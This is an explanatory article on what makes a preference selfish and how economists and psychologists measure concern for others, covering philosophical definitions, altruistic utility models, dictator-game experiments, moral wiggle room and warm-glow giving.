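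Joseph Butler, an English bishop, answered this argument in a 1726 book of sermons. He pointed out that if having a desire is enough to make it "self-love", no creature could act from anything else. But who has a desire is separate from what the desire is for. Mara's wish is her own, but it is a wish for her son's schooling. The word "satisfaction" causes a similar confusion. The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished wanting a desire to be satisfied, which is just wanting the desired thing to happen, from wanting one's own satisfaction, which is a state of mind.

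Butler also argued that pleasure often depends on a desire for something other than pleasure. People enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because they have an appetite for food. According to one story, Abraham Lincoln was arguing that everyone is selfish when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. He said he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. On Butler's reasoning, leaving them would have disturbed Lincoln only because he already wanted them to be safe.

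The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson found a gap in Butler's argument. Lincoln may have wanted the piglets to be safe only as a means to his own peace of mind, just as someone may want food only for the pleasure of eating. Butler showed that people want things other than pleasure, but he didn't show that they want them for their own sake. His argument does show that we can't infer a selfish motive merely from the pleasure that follows a good deed.

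A definition that makes everyone selfish is also trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others with one who pushes someone else onto it to save himself. Each does what he most wants, so by this definition they are equally selfish. The philosopher Joel Feinberg complained that until egoists describe what unselfish behaviour would look like, we don't know what they mean by calling all behaviour selfish. Egoists can reply that their claim is about ultimate desires, and that a single ultimate desire for someone else's good would refute it. This reply makes egoism a real theory, but it defines selfishness by what people ultimately desire rather than by whether they do what they most want.

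Schmid rejects even the premise that people always act on their own desires. When someone moves along a park bench to make room for a stranger, he argues, the intention to move must be their own, but the desire behind it may be the stranger's desire to sit down. Most philosophers find this puzzling and assume the person must have wanted to help. In either case, the person ranked moving above staying put, so the preference was theirs and would still count as selfish under the definition.

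### One's own consumption

Economists usually mean something narrower. In many of their models, people are selfish if they care only about their own consumption. Such a person is indifferent between any two states of society in which they consume the same things, however differently other people fare. If *x*ᵢ is what person *i* consumes, their utility has the form

*u*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) = *v*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ),

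so that everyone else's consumption drops out. These people have what Kenneth Arrow called tastes, and no further values.

The definition is precise only if we can list what a person consumes. While the walker still visits the valley, she arguably consumes the view, like the warmth of a shared fire, but she no longer does once she can't visit. She might still consume the belief that the valley is unspoiled, but she wants it to actually be unspoiled. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay *Where do selfish values come from?* makes the same point about the ducks in a childhood pond. Someone who cared only about how many ducks they believed were there could take a drug that changed their belief.

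Similarly, giving for the warm glow is selfish if we count "having given €50" among the goods that the donor consumes, but not if we count only what people can buy for themselves. Economists often treat a household as a single consumer, which makes Mara's spending on her son's schooling part of her household's own consumption. If we allowed entries such as "living in a world where my old partner is ruined", revenge would also be consumption, and every preference would again be selfish by definition.

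A short list causes the opposite problem. Revenge and envy then don't count as selfish, because they depend on how other people fare, yet it seems wrong to class them with kindness. The term "other-regarding" avoids this difficulty because it covers both goodwill and ill will, but it doesn't separate selfish preferences from unselfish ones.

### One's own well-being

Perhaps a preference is selfish if it is for something that is part of the holder's own well-being. Comfort and pleasure qualify on most theories of well-being, whether or not a person has to buy them. But the definition fails badly on the theory that a life goes well to the extent that a person gets what they most want, because it then counts whatever they most want as selfish, even if that is to help others.

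The philosopher Mark Overvold argued in 1980 that this theory makes self-sacrifice impossible. The argument has three premises:

1. An act is self-sacrifice only if it isn't in the person's best interest.
2. The outcome in a person's best interest is the one they most want.
3. Someone who acts freely, rationally and with full information chooses the outcome they most want.

If whatever a person most wants is automatically part of their own well-being, then pursuing it is selfish, and a person who does so can never sacrifice their own interests.

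Appel (2021), in *Three Papers in Ethics*, illustrates the problem with a case by the philosopher Chris Heathwood. Alice can spend Friday night at a disco with her friends or volunteer at a soup kitchen, and she volunteers. Appel assigns these benefits to her:

| | Disco | Soup kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Her own pleasure | 20 | 10 |
| Satisfaction of her wish to help others | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 35 | 50 |

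Alice gives up the more enjoyable evening for the sake of strangers, but the totals imply that she has done what is best for herself.

The theory does allow some self-sacrifice. Appel imagines a politician who resigns to spend time with her children, knowing that in a month she will want her job back and won't be able to get it. If her later frustration is strong enough, she has made herself worse off overall. But this depends on her desires changing, and Alice's don't.

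Overvold's solution was to count only desires for things that couldn't happen if the person didn't exist. The soup kitchen's visitors could eat without Alice, so her wish to feed them doesn't count, and neither does the walker's wish for the valley. The poet's case is less clear, because readers can admire her after she has died but couldn't if she had never existed.

Another philosopher, David Sobel, objects that people also make sacrifices for things that do require their existence. Suppose a boy named George cuts down his parents' cherry tree and admits it because he wants to be honest, even though admitting it does him great harm. George can't be honest without existing, so Overvold's rule counts his honesty as a benefit to him. Appel isn't sure that George is sacrificing himself if he cares mainly about his own virtue, and offers a different objection. In Appel's example, a lawyer takes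 on a case that means little to her and leaves one she cares about deeply to a better-qualified colleague. Under the rule, she can benefit from winning the first case but not from her colleague's winning the second.

We could instead leave out every desire for the good of others. Appel objects that whether an event benefits someone would then depend oddly on their reasons for wanting it. George's honesty could benefit his brother if the brother wants it because he dislikes lying, but not if he wants it because he is worried about George. The proposal also requires us to know already which desires are for the good of others, which is part of what a definition of selfishness should tell us.

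Heathwood later proposed counting only desires for things that genuinely appeal to a person. People who take out the rubbish without feeling like it want to do so only in the sense that they do it willingly. If Alice goes to the soup kitchen purely out of duty, her wish to go doesn't count, and she makes a sacrifice. But Appel describes a poor graduate student who gives her life savings to famine relief because she is passionate about the cause. Giving the money appeals to her, so on this proposal she makes no sacrifice. It is odd to deny that she made a sacrifice just because she was glad to make it.

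Some philosophers have reconsidered what self-sacrifice is. Heathwood suggested in an earlier article that Alice makes no sacrifice if she would have spent the evening at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen. Connie Rosati argues that a sacrifice can be best for the person who makes it, if they give up something central to their life, such as a limb or a great love. On her account, a conductor who retires for the sake of the music makes a sacrifice, but Alice doesn't make one by giving up a night out.

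Appel also thinks that people can benefit from their own sacrifices, and gives the example of a rescue in Paris in 2018. Mamoudou Gassama, a recent immigrant from Mali, climbed the outside of a building to save a child dangling four storeys up. France gave him citizenship, so the rescue may well have been the best thing he could have done for himself, but he hadn't expected that reward when he risked his life. For Appel, an act is self-sacrificial if the person acts for the sake of something other than themselves, and if the costs they foresaw and weighed exceed the benefits they sought for themselves. Expecting a reward doesn't matter unless it is part of the motive. To apply this rule to Alice, we ignore the second row of the table. She gave up 20 for 10, which is a sacrifice, although she is better off by 15 overall.

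This reply is the most convincing, because it fits both cases and works with any theory of well-being. But it can't save the definition of selfishness, because it relies on a distinction between acting for one's own sake and for the sake of something else. Appel doesn't claim to reduce motivation to anything more basic.

Unselfishness doesn't require sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* (2016) describes a man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket and calls the box office so that someone else can have it. He acts entirely for another person's sake and loses nothing. The entry calls altruism "strong" if the person expects to lose by it, and "weak" if they are at least partly moved by someone else's good.

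### Ultimate desires

The standard approach in the debate about egoism is to look for the ultimate desire behind a preference. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desire is egoistic if it concerns what the person perceives as their own benefit and nobody else's, and altruistic if it concerns what they perceive as the benefit of at least one other person. A preference is then selfish if the ultimate desire behind it is egoistic.

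This definition avoids Overvold's problem because it refers to what people perceive as their own benefit. Alice thinks of a hot meal as good for the person who eats it. Even if the right theory of well-being implies that feeding people also benefits her, that isn't why she does it. The poet, however, thinks of her future fame as good for herself, so her wish is selfish even if nothing can benefit the dead.

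Under this definition, a wish about oneself can be unselfish. A surgeon may want a good night's sleep only for the sake of the patients she will operate on the next day. A wish about someone else can also be selfish, as when a nephew sincerely wants his aunt to enjoy his visits, but only because he hopes to inherit her house.

Some ultimate desires are neither egoistic nor altruistic. Butler gave the example of revenge, which aims at another person's harm and needn't aim at one's own good. The walker's wish for the valley also belongs here if she wants it for no one's sake. So does the desire of Williams's madman, who wants chimpanzees to hold a tea party in a cathedral and might arrange for it in his will. If people have even one such desire, egoism is false, but that doesn't show that anyone is altruistic.

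Motives can also be mixed. A driver may slow down near children partly to avoid hurting them and partly to avoid punishment. We can classify each of these motives separately. A single desire that concerns two people is harder to classify. Suppose Mara wants, for its own sake, that she and her son be happy together. The definition makes this desire altruistic because it includes someone else's benefit. One could just as reasonably reserve "altruistic" for desires that concern only other people, in which case Mara's desire would be neither selfish nor altruistic.

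We could split her wish to pay for his schooling herself into a desire that he finish school and a desire to be the one who makes that possible. The second desire is about her, but it isn't obviously for her benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an egoist might explain a desire to be the one who helps as a desire for power. That explanation would fit some parents, but not those who see paying as part of being a good parent.

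Parents are a difficult case for psychological egoism, the theory that people ultimately desire only their own good. David Hume asked what interest a mother could be pursuing if she ruined her health nursing a sick child and then died of grief when the child died. Parents also plan for their children to prosper long after they themselves have died. A defender of egoism could reply that parents enjoy the thought of that prosperity now, but a parent who doubts that the plan will work gets little comfort from it and may go ahead anyway.

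Sober and Wilson add an evolutionary argument for altruism. If parents cared only about their own pleasure and pain, they would look after a child only when its distress upset them enough and they believed that helping was the best way to feel better. Either condition could fail. A parent who directly wants the child to be well doesn't depend on them, so natural selection should have favoured direct concern. But evolution doesn't always produce the more reliable design. People have only one liver, and they flee from danger because they feel afraid, not just because they believe they are in danger. Direct concern for the child might also be too weak to overcome a parent's other desires. The argument makes altruism plausible but doesn't settle whether it exists, a question that experiments on motives address more directly.

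The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a more modest theory, which he called predominant egoism. On this view, people rarely act unselfishly, and when they do, they usually either give up little while others gain a lot, or help family and friends. The soldier who falls on a grenade doesn't refute this theory, because it allows for exceptions.

### Preferences about "me"

Suppose John sees a man whose hair is on fire and wants to help him, not realising that he is looking at himself in a mirror. The person he wants to help is himself, but his desire doesn't seem selfish. This suggests another definition, on which a preference is selfish if its holder can't fully state it without using "I" or "me".

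It isn't obvious how anyone comes to have such preferences. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai observes that people seem to care more about themselves than about others, although nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. The essay takes three possible explanations from theories of how to design AI systems. A selfish agent could

- care only about its own perceptions, such as its own pleasure;
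- have fixed goals that include a detailed description of itself;
- start out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

The second design can't describe a newborn baby. The first leads to trouble when someone can be copied, though it seems natural because people feel only their own pleasures and pains. In the comments below the essay, someone imagines that one of two copies will have to choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, a selfish person who thinks she is equally likely to end up as either copy hopes that the copy who chooses will pick the two units, because her expected pleasure is then 0.5 × 2 = 1 instead of 0.5. But after the copying, that copy is selfish too, and takes the one unit for itself. The original person would therefore want to change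 her values in advance.

An agent of the second kind wouldn't have this problem. If its description of itself fitted both copies, it would choose the two units both before and after the copying. Wei Dai suggests that an AI system of the third kind would therefore freeze its current values and turn itself into the second kind. A person might instead decide that letting their concern for others shrink had been a mistake, and try to return to their earlier values. If they returned to the values they had before their first observation, they would no longer be selfish. The essay doesn't settle which response is better.

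Another commenter doubts that selfishness requires a detailed description. "Me" can refer to whoever is having the thought, just as the same memory address can refer to different data on different computers. This explains how a baby could care about itself without knowing much about itself, and why the copies' interests diverge, since each copy's "me" refers only to that copy.

The woman's concern for her copy could therefore be any of three preferences. She may want good things for whoever she will be, for anyone with her memories and character, or for the copy as a separate person, as she would for a sister. She can't describe the first without referring to herself as "me", and the third isn't selfish. The second is a borderline case, because it favours people like her whether or not any of them is her.

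However, the definition is too broad. George wants to be honest himself, which is different from wanting there to be more honesty in the world. And Mara wants *her* son to finish school. If she learned that her son had been switched at birth, she might go on caring about the boy she had raised, or she might transfer some of her concern to the one she gave birth to. In the second case, her preference refers to her, but that doesn't make it selfish. Appel gives the example of Darth Vader in *Star Wars*, who risks his life for his own son but wouldn't for anyone else's. Vader chooses whom to help because of their relation to him, yet he helps his son for his son's sake. The philosopher C. D. Broad called this kind of concern self-referential altruism.

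A selfish person considers only how well their own life goes, while an impartial altruist gives equal weight to how well everyone's life goes. One might therefore think of altruism as selfish people's concern for themselves, extended to everyone.

This picture explains why impartial people don't favour themselves, but it depends on already knowing what is in each person's interest. It can also lead an altruist to give people something other than what they want. Suppose a friend of Alice's wants to spend €50 for her sake. If he considers only her self-interest, he buys her a disco ticket, although she would rather he gave the money to the soup kitchen. The picture also doesn't cover someone who wants only that the world contain as many cathedrals as possible, because that person isn't looking after anyone's interests, including their own.

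### Disregard for others

Wanting a well-earned nap that won't inconvenience anyone is self-interested, but people wouldn't ordinarily call it selfish. All the definitions so far miss this distinction.

*Psychological Selfishness* (2022), by the psychologists Ryan Carlson, Chance Adkins, M. J. Crockett and Margaret Clark, proposes that people perceive selfishness in themselves or others when they detect a desire to benefit oneself that disregards both what others want and what society expects in the situation. For example, a guest's desire for a third slice of cake seems selfish if others haven't eaten, but not if there is plenty left. The paper argues that noticing and discouraging such desires helps people maintain close relationships and live together.

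They are describing when people see selfishness, but we can use their account as a definition and call a preference selfish if it meets these conditions. The donor who enjoys giving then isn't selfish, because his pleasure comes at nobody's expense. However, Carlson (2018) describes research suggesting that people don't regard a good deed as altruistic if the person who did it benefited, although other work challenges this. The poet is selfish only if, say, she neglects her family to write. The man who wants revenge isn't trying to benefit himself, so "malicious" describes him better than "selfish".

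On this definition, calling a preference selfish is partly a moral verdict. If two people disagree about what Mara owes others, they can disagree about whether she is selfish even when they agree on what she wants and why. The verdict also depends on whose expectations we use. In a community that expects girls to leave school to look after their brothers, a girl who wants to stay in school would count as selfish. We could avoid this by using only justified expectations, but then we would need a moral theory before we could classify anyone's preferences.

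Some people use "selfishness" without meaning it as a criticism. Kaufman and Jauk (2020), in *Healthy Selfishness and Pathological Altruism*, developed questionnaires to measure both traits in two studies, with 370 and 891 participants. People who scored higher on healthy selfishness tended to have greater psychological well-being. The term "healthy selfishness" suggests that selfishness doesn't always involve disregarding others more than one should.

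### How the definitions sort the cases

The table shows whether each of the six preferences is selfish under each definition. Own well-being has two rows because many of the answers depend on which theory of well-being is used.

| Selfish if it… | Son's schooling | Warm glow | Fame after death | Revenge | Unspoiled valley | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is the holder's own preference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
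| depends only on the holder's own consumption | Depends | Depends | No | No | No | Depends |
| aims at the holder's well-being, meaning whatever they most want | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| aims at the holder's well-being, in a narrower sense | No | Yes | Depends | No | No | Depends |
| comes from an ultimate desire for what the holder sees as their own benefit | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Depends |
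| refers to the holder as "me" | Depends | Yes | Yes | Depends | No | Depends |
| seeks the holder's benefit and disregards others more than norms allow | No | No | Depends | No | No | Depends |

Only the two definitions that classify everyone as selfish give a definite answer about the copy. Any other definition has to specify what counts as the self, which could be one living body, everyone who shares a set of memories, or even a household. Ordinary usage doesn't settle this for copies, because no one has encountered one. The same question arises about a person's distant future.

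A definition must also specify which goods count as benefits to the self. If the list is too long, every preference becomes selfish, but one that is too short can leave out the warm glow. Using the holder's own view of what benefits them avoids choosing a theory of well-being, but it makes the answer depend on beliefs that may be mistaken. A Stoic who avoids pain while denying that it is bad for him wouldn't count as pursuing his own benefit.

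The third choice is which level of desire to examine. The nephew's wish for his aunt's happiness looks unselfish by itself, but selfish once we consider the ultimate desire behind it.

Finally, the definition may include a norm, so that "selfish" can be a criticism, as it is in everyday speech. If it doesn't, the word describes only what people want, and whether there is anything wrong with that is a separate question.

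A definition that sorts preferences by whom they are meant to benefit works best if it is based on ultimate desires, uses the person's own view of what benefits them, and leaves out norms. Under this definition, Mara's wish for a cigarette is selfish even if she smokes alone in a field.

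## Measuring how much people care about others

Researchers can't observe ultimate desires directly, so they measure how much money, time or comfort people give up for someone else. Economists summarise these choices as the weight people give to another person's gains relative to their own. To try to find out why people help, psychologists have varied the situation, for example by making it easy to walk away from someone in pain.

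### A weight on another person's gains

In the simplest model, Ann's utility is what she gets plus a weight times what Ben gets:

*U* = *x* + *a* × *y*.

Here *x* is Ann's payoff, *y* is Ben's and *a* is the weight. If *a* is 0.5, Ann gives up a dollar whenever Ben gains more than two dollars from it. If *a* is 0, she doesn't care what he gets, and if *a* is negative, she will pay to make him worse off.

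This model predicts that people give either everything or nothing. Suppose Ann has $10 and can give any part of it to Ben. Each dollar she gives lowers her utility by 1 and raises it by *a*, so she keeps all $10 if *a* is below 1 and gives it all if *a* is above 1. But in experiments, many people give $2 or $5. A model can predict such gifts if it assumes that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. For example, if Ann's utility is ln *x* + 0.25 × ln *y*, she gives $2.

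In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt suggested instead that people dislike inequality. In their model, Ann's utility is

*x* − *e* × (*y* − *x*) when she has less than Ben, and

*x* − *g* × (*x* − *y*) when she has more.

The number *e* measures how much she minds being behind (envy), and *g* how much she minds being ahead (guilt). When Ben has less than she does, giving him a dollar costs her $1 but narrows the gap between them by $2, so she splits the $10 evenly if *g* is above 0.5 and gives nothing if it is below. This explains the even splits but not the gifts of $2.

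Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published a more general form in 2002:

*U* = (1 − *w*) × *x* + *w* × *y*,

where *w* has one value when Ann is ahead and another when she is behind. Fehr and Schmidt's model is the case in which *w* equals *g* when she is ahead and −*e* when she is behind. But *w* can also be positive in both cases, which describes someone who would help even a richer person if the gain were large enough. Charness and Rabin also let the weight fall if the other person has behaved badly.

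A single choice rarely shows which model is right. Suppose Ann chooses $5 each for herself and Ben over $6 for herself and $1 for him. In the simplest model, this means that *a* is more than 0.25. In Fehr and Schmidt's, it means that *g* is more than 0.2, and in Charness and Rabin's, that *w* is more than 0.2 when she is ahead. She may also believe in equal shares as a rule, or be afraid of looking mean.

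Observing more of a person's choices rules out some explanations. If Ann can have $5 while Ben gets either $5 or $9, a positive weight on Ben's money favours the $9, and a dislike of inequality favours the $5. If she would pay $1 to give Ben $3 when he is poorer than she is but not when he is richer, no single weight *a* fits her choices. Either her weight depends on who is ahead, or she thinks a richer person benefits less from an extra dollar. Andreoni's *Preferences for Altruism* points out that a carefully designed experiment can always contradict most of these models, and that people may also differ in what they consider fair.

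### Envy and pride

The computer scientist Stuart Russell includes envy and pride in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about designing machines that serve people's preferences. Let *u*₁ be Ann's well-being and *u*₂ Ben's, and suppose that Ann cares about Ben with a weight of *c*. Envy makes her unhappy in proportion to how far he is ahead, and pride makes her happy in proportion to how far she is. With weights of *e* and *p* on these feelings, her utility is

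*u*₁ + *c* × *u*₂ − *e* × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *p* × (*u*₁ − *u*₂),

which we can rearrange as

(1 + *e* + *p*) × *u*₁ + (*c* − *e* − *p*) × *u*₂.

Envy and pride reduce the weight on Ben, just as a wish to harm him would. If *c* is 0.3 and *e* and *p* are 0.2 each, Ann's utility is 1.4*u*₁ − 0.1*u*₂. She is fond of Ben, but she would still be slightly happier if he were worse off and nothing else changed. She would make the same choices as someone who felt no envy or pride but mildly disliked him. The weight that an experiment measures is therefore a net figure, which may combine kindness with envy, pride or a wish to harm.

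### When two people care about each other

So far, Ann has cared only about Ben's own payoff or well-being. But if Ben also cares about Ann, how well off he is overall depends partly on her. Suppose that Ann gives Ben's overall utility a weight of *a*, and he gives hers a weight of *b*:

*U*₁ = *u*₁ + *aU*₂ and *U*₂ = *u*₂ + *bU*₁,

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are what each gets from their own circumstances. Putting the second equation into the first gives *U*₁ = *u*₁ + *au*₂ + *abU*₁, and therefore

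*U*₁ = (*u*₁ + *au*₂)/(1 − *ab*).

Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 0.5, and that Ann and Ben are choosing a restaurant for dinner together.

| | Ann's enjoyment of the food | Ben's enjoyment of the food | Ann's overall utility | Ben's overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 6 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Greek | 4 | 6 | 9.3 | 10.7 |

At the Thai restaurant, Ann gets (6 + 0.5 × 3)/0.75 = 10. We can also add this up step by step. Ann enjoys her food (6) and is pleased that Ben enjoys his (1.5). Ben is pleased that she enjoys hers, which pleases her in turn (another 1.5), and so on. Each full round adds a quarter as much as the one before, because *ab* is 0.25, so the total approaches 10.

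Ann and Ben care about each other, but Ann still prefers the Thai restaurant and Ben the Greek one. *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) shows that two people whose utilities add up in this way rank the options identically only in extreme cases.

David Bell and Ralph Keeney objected that such models count the same pleasure twice, and proposed counting only each person's enjoyment of their own outcome. Simon and colleagues replied that solving both equations at once avoids an endless calculation, and that people who care about others usually care about everything that makes those others happy. For two people, the choice of model has no effect on behaviour. Dividing Ann's utility by 0.75 doesn't change how she ranks her options, so she chooses as she would if she gave Ben's enjoyment of his food a weight of 0.5 and ignored the rest of his happiness.

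When three people are involved, giving weight to one person's overall utility can also give weight to someone that person cares about. Suppose a grandmother gives her daughter's overall utility a weight of 0.5, and the daughter gives a friend's overall utility the same weight. The grandmother then indirectly gives the friend's utility a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so she has a reason to help the friend even if they have never met.

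If *ab* reaches 1, the equations no longer make sense. With *a* and *b* both equal to 1, the Thai dinner would give Ann 6 + *U*₂ and Ben 3 + *U*₁, so *U*₁ would have to equal *U*₁ + 9. Each person's pleasure would add an equal amount to the other's, and the total would grow forever. If both weights are 2, the equations have a solution, but it is absurd. Ann's utility is −4 and Ben's is −5, and better food would make both of them more miserable. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) discusses examples like these, which go back to the economist David Pearce. It also describes a couple in which each person's utility is the square root of the other's. Both utilities could be 0 or both could be 1, so the same circumstances fit an unhappy couple and a happy one.

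*Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) works out when larger groups, including endless chains of generations, avoid these problems. A finite group of people who wish each other well avoids them if the weights each person gives to the others add up to less than 1. In a family of ten, everyone can give each of their nine relatives a weight of 0.1, for a total of 0.9, but not 0.12, for a total of 1.08.

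This limit applies only when people give weight to each other's overall happiness, which already includes their concern for one another. It doesn't limit how much one person can love another. Ann could care five times as much about Ben's dinner as about her own without contradiction.

Ray and Vohra prove that when such a system has one stable solution, people who each pursue their own utility reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, whether they love or hate each other. But the proof requires that each person affect others only through how well off that person is. It therefore doesn't cover the two rich people who would both gain if both fed a poor one, because food helps the poor person directly, regardless of how the giver feels.

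### What people give to strangers

The dictator game is the usual way to measure how much weight people give to a stranger's interests. One person, the dictator, receives some money and can give any part of it to an anonymous recipient, who has no say. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred such experiments. On average, dictators gave about 28% of the money. Around 36% of them gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything.

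These figures show that many people will pay to benefit a stranger, but one gift from each person doesn't show whether they have a stable preference for giving. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested this by changing what it costs to give. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and another student. A token might be worth one point to the student who kept it and three to the recipient, or the reverse, and each point was worth 10 cents. When tokens were worth the same to both, students gave away 23% of the money on average. With 40 tokens to divide, they passed 32% of them on average when passing a token tripled its value, and 20% when passing one cut its value to a third.

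Andreoni and Miller then looked for contradictory choices. Suppose a student has 60 tokens, each worth two points if he keeps it and one if he passes it, and he chooses 20 points for himself and 50 for the recipient. Next, the values are reversed, and he chooses 50 for himself and 20 for the recipient. The first decision implies that he prefers 20 and 50 to 50 and 20, because he could have had 50 and 35. The second implies the opposite, because he could have had 20 and 80. No utility function that values both people's gains could produce both decisions.

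Only 18 of the 176 students contradicted themselves, and only three did so seriously. If people had chosen at random, 78% would have contradicted themselves in the eight decisions that most students made. About 23% of the students were perfectly selfish, 14% always equalised the payoffs, and 6% always gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them. The rest didn't fit any of these patterns exactly, but when Andreoni and Miller sorted all the students by the closest pattern, 47% were nearest to selfishness, 30% to equality and 22% to the largest total payoff.

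In one session, the students could also destroy money. For example, a student due $1 while the recipient got $13 could reduce the amounts to 60 cents and $7.80, or to nothing. About 23% were willing to give up some money this way, which is consistent with people putting a negative weight on the payoffs of those who are far ahead of them.

Giving therefore follows the same logic as buying apples and pears, at least within one experiment, so economists can predict how much more someone will give if giving becomes cheaper. But a student who wants the recipient to have money and one who wants to feel generous can make equally consistent choices.

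### Adding the option to take

The weight also changes with the options available. In an experiment that John List published in 2007, both people in a pair received $5, and one of them received another $5 to share. About 71% gave something. When that person could also take $1 from the other, 35% gave anything, and when they could take up to $5, only 10% did.

If Ann has a stable ranking of payoffs and prefers giving $1 to giving nothing, she should still have that preference when she can also take money. She might stop giving if she liked taking even more, but it would be odd to rank taking $1 first, giving $1 second, and doing neither last. A more natural explanation for why she would stop is that giving nothing is the meanest thing she can do in the ordinary game, but seems quite decent when she could have taken $5.

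Engel's analysis found that the option to take had no significant effect on giving. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann confirmed most of Engel's results but disagreed with how he had coded that option. Their reanalysis found that the option reduced giving substantially. Measured generosity thus partly reflects what people think the situation calls for, and we can't apply the 28% figure to everyday life, where people have many chances to take.

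### Choosing not to know

People may also give because they can't avoid knowing what happens if they don't. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) first had 19 dictators choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for the recipient, or $5 for each. Seventy-four percent chose $5 each.

Other dictators saw only their own payoffs, $6 or $5. They knew that the recipient's corresponding payoffs were equally likely to be $1 and $5, as before, or $5 and $1, in which case the $6 option was better for both. They could click a button to find out for free. Of these 32 people, 44% didn't click. Among those whose payoffs were the same as in the original game, only 38% chose $5 each.

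A weight on the recipient's payoff can't explain this. If Ann doesn't click and takes the $6, the recipient gets $3 on average, and her expected utility is 6 + 3*a*. If she clicks, she can choose $5 each in one case, and $6 for herself and $5 for the recipient in the other, so her expected utility is 5.5 + 5*a*. Clicking is better if *a* is above 0.25, the same threshold above which she would choose $5 each in the original game. Everyone who would share when they know the payoffs should therefore click to see them.

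In another version, two dictators decided together, and the recipient got $1 only if both chose the selfish option. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) points out that neither dictator takes the blame alone. About 65% chose the selfish option, compared with 26% in the original game. Concern for others explains a little of this difference, because the selfish result also gives the other dictator an extra dollar. Someone who cares equally about the other dictator and the recipient would share only if *a* were above 1/3, rather than 1/4, so this affects only people whose *a* is between 1/4 and 1/3.

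Dana and colleagues concluded that many people want to appear fair, to themselves or to others, more than they want a fair result. Their groups were small, but Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed that people avoid learning how their choices affect others even when the experimenters can't tell who chose what. In 2023, Linh Vu and colleagues combined data from 22 articles, covering 6,531 participants, and found that 40% chose not to know how their decisions would affect others. The option to remain ignorant reduced generous choices by about 16 percentage points.

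Vu and colleagues also found that people who chose to find out were more generous than people who received the information without asking. This suggests that the choice partly separates those who care from those who don't. Most people in these studies did want to know, so it would be too strong to say that generosity in experiments is all for show. Avoiding the information also doesn't prove that someone doesn't care, because a person indifferent to the recipient would have no reason to avoid it.

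### Social value orientation

Psychologists often measure concern for others with a short test of what they call social value orientation. In one common version, people choose nine times among three ways of dividing points between themselves and a stranger, such as:

- 480 for themselves and 80 for the stranger;
- 540 for themselves and 280 for the stranger;
- 480 for each.

The test classifies people who prefer the first division as competitive, because they give up 60 points to be further ahead. It classifies those who prefer the second as individualistic and those who prefer the third as prosocial. A person gets a label only if they choose the same type of division at least six times.

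Other versions place people on a continuous scale. The possible divisions are plotted on a circle, with the person's own points on the horizontal axis and the stranger's on the vertical axis. Someone who cares only about their own points picks the division furthest to the right, at an angle of 0°. Someone who gives the stranger a weight of *a* in the simplest model picks the division at the angle whose tangent is *a*, so the angle is another way of writing the weight. A weight of 0.5 gives an angle of about 27°, equal weight gives 45°, and a negative weight gives a negative angle.

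Studies usually classify up to 60% of adults as prosocial, 30–40% as individualistic and 5–10% as competitive. The results help predict who will cooperate in other experiments and who will donate to charity, so they reflect more than a passing mood. But the division of 480 each has both the largest total and equal shares, so choosing it doesn't show which of these a person wants. Some newer tests include extra questions to separate the two motives. The tests also measure how people treat a stranger they know nothing about. Mara might give a stranger a weight of 0.2 but her son a weight of 2.

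### Warm glow or concern for the recipient

We can test whether donors care about the recipient or give for the warm glow by seeing what they do when someone else gives first.

Suppose Mara has $46 and can give some of it to a child who already has $4 from a foundation. She gives $16, so the child has $20 and she keeps $30. Now suppose $6 of Mara's money first goes to the foundation, which passes it on to the child, so Mara starts with $40 and the child with $10. If she cares only about how much each of them ends up with, she should give $10, which leaves them both with the same amounts as before. If she gives only for the warm glow, meaning the good feeling she gets from giving, the foundation's gift doesn't replace her own. She might give a little less because she has less to spend, but she wouldn't reduce her gift by the full $6.

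Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie carried out this test in 2017. They matched each participant with a different child whose family had suffered a house fire, so that nobody else in the experiment could help the same child. They moved $6 from the participant's budget to the foundation's gift, once when the foundation was giving little (from $4 to $10) and once when it was giving more (from $28 to $34). Participants reduced their own gifts by nearly the whole $6 in the first case and by less in the second. The researchers concluded that warm glow played some part but most of the giving came from concern for the child.

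We should expect this difference between the two cases if people have both motives. The more a child already has, the less another dollar helps, but the pleasure of giving it, or warm glow, needn't shrink. Warm glow may therefore account for much more of what people give to a large charity, where one person's gift makes almost no difference to the total. Earlier experiments measured the reduction at only one level of giving by others, so they couldn't show how strong each motive was.

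The experiment can't show why people wanted the child to have more. A participant who gave only to relieve guilt about the child's misfortune might also have given $6 less once the foundation had given more. The experiment also doesn't establish pure altruism, which is concern for another's well-being as that person judges it, because participants decided only how much to give, not whether to follow the child's wishes.

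### Escaping the sight of suffering

The psychologist Daniel Batson has tried to test ultimate desires more directly. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that feeling sympathy and compassion for someone in need produces an ultimate desire to help them. An egoist can reply, as with Lincoln and the piglets, that people help only to stop feeling bad. If so, they should be just as happy to leave when leaving is easy.

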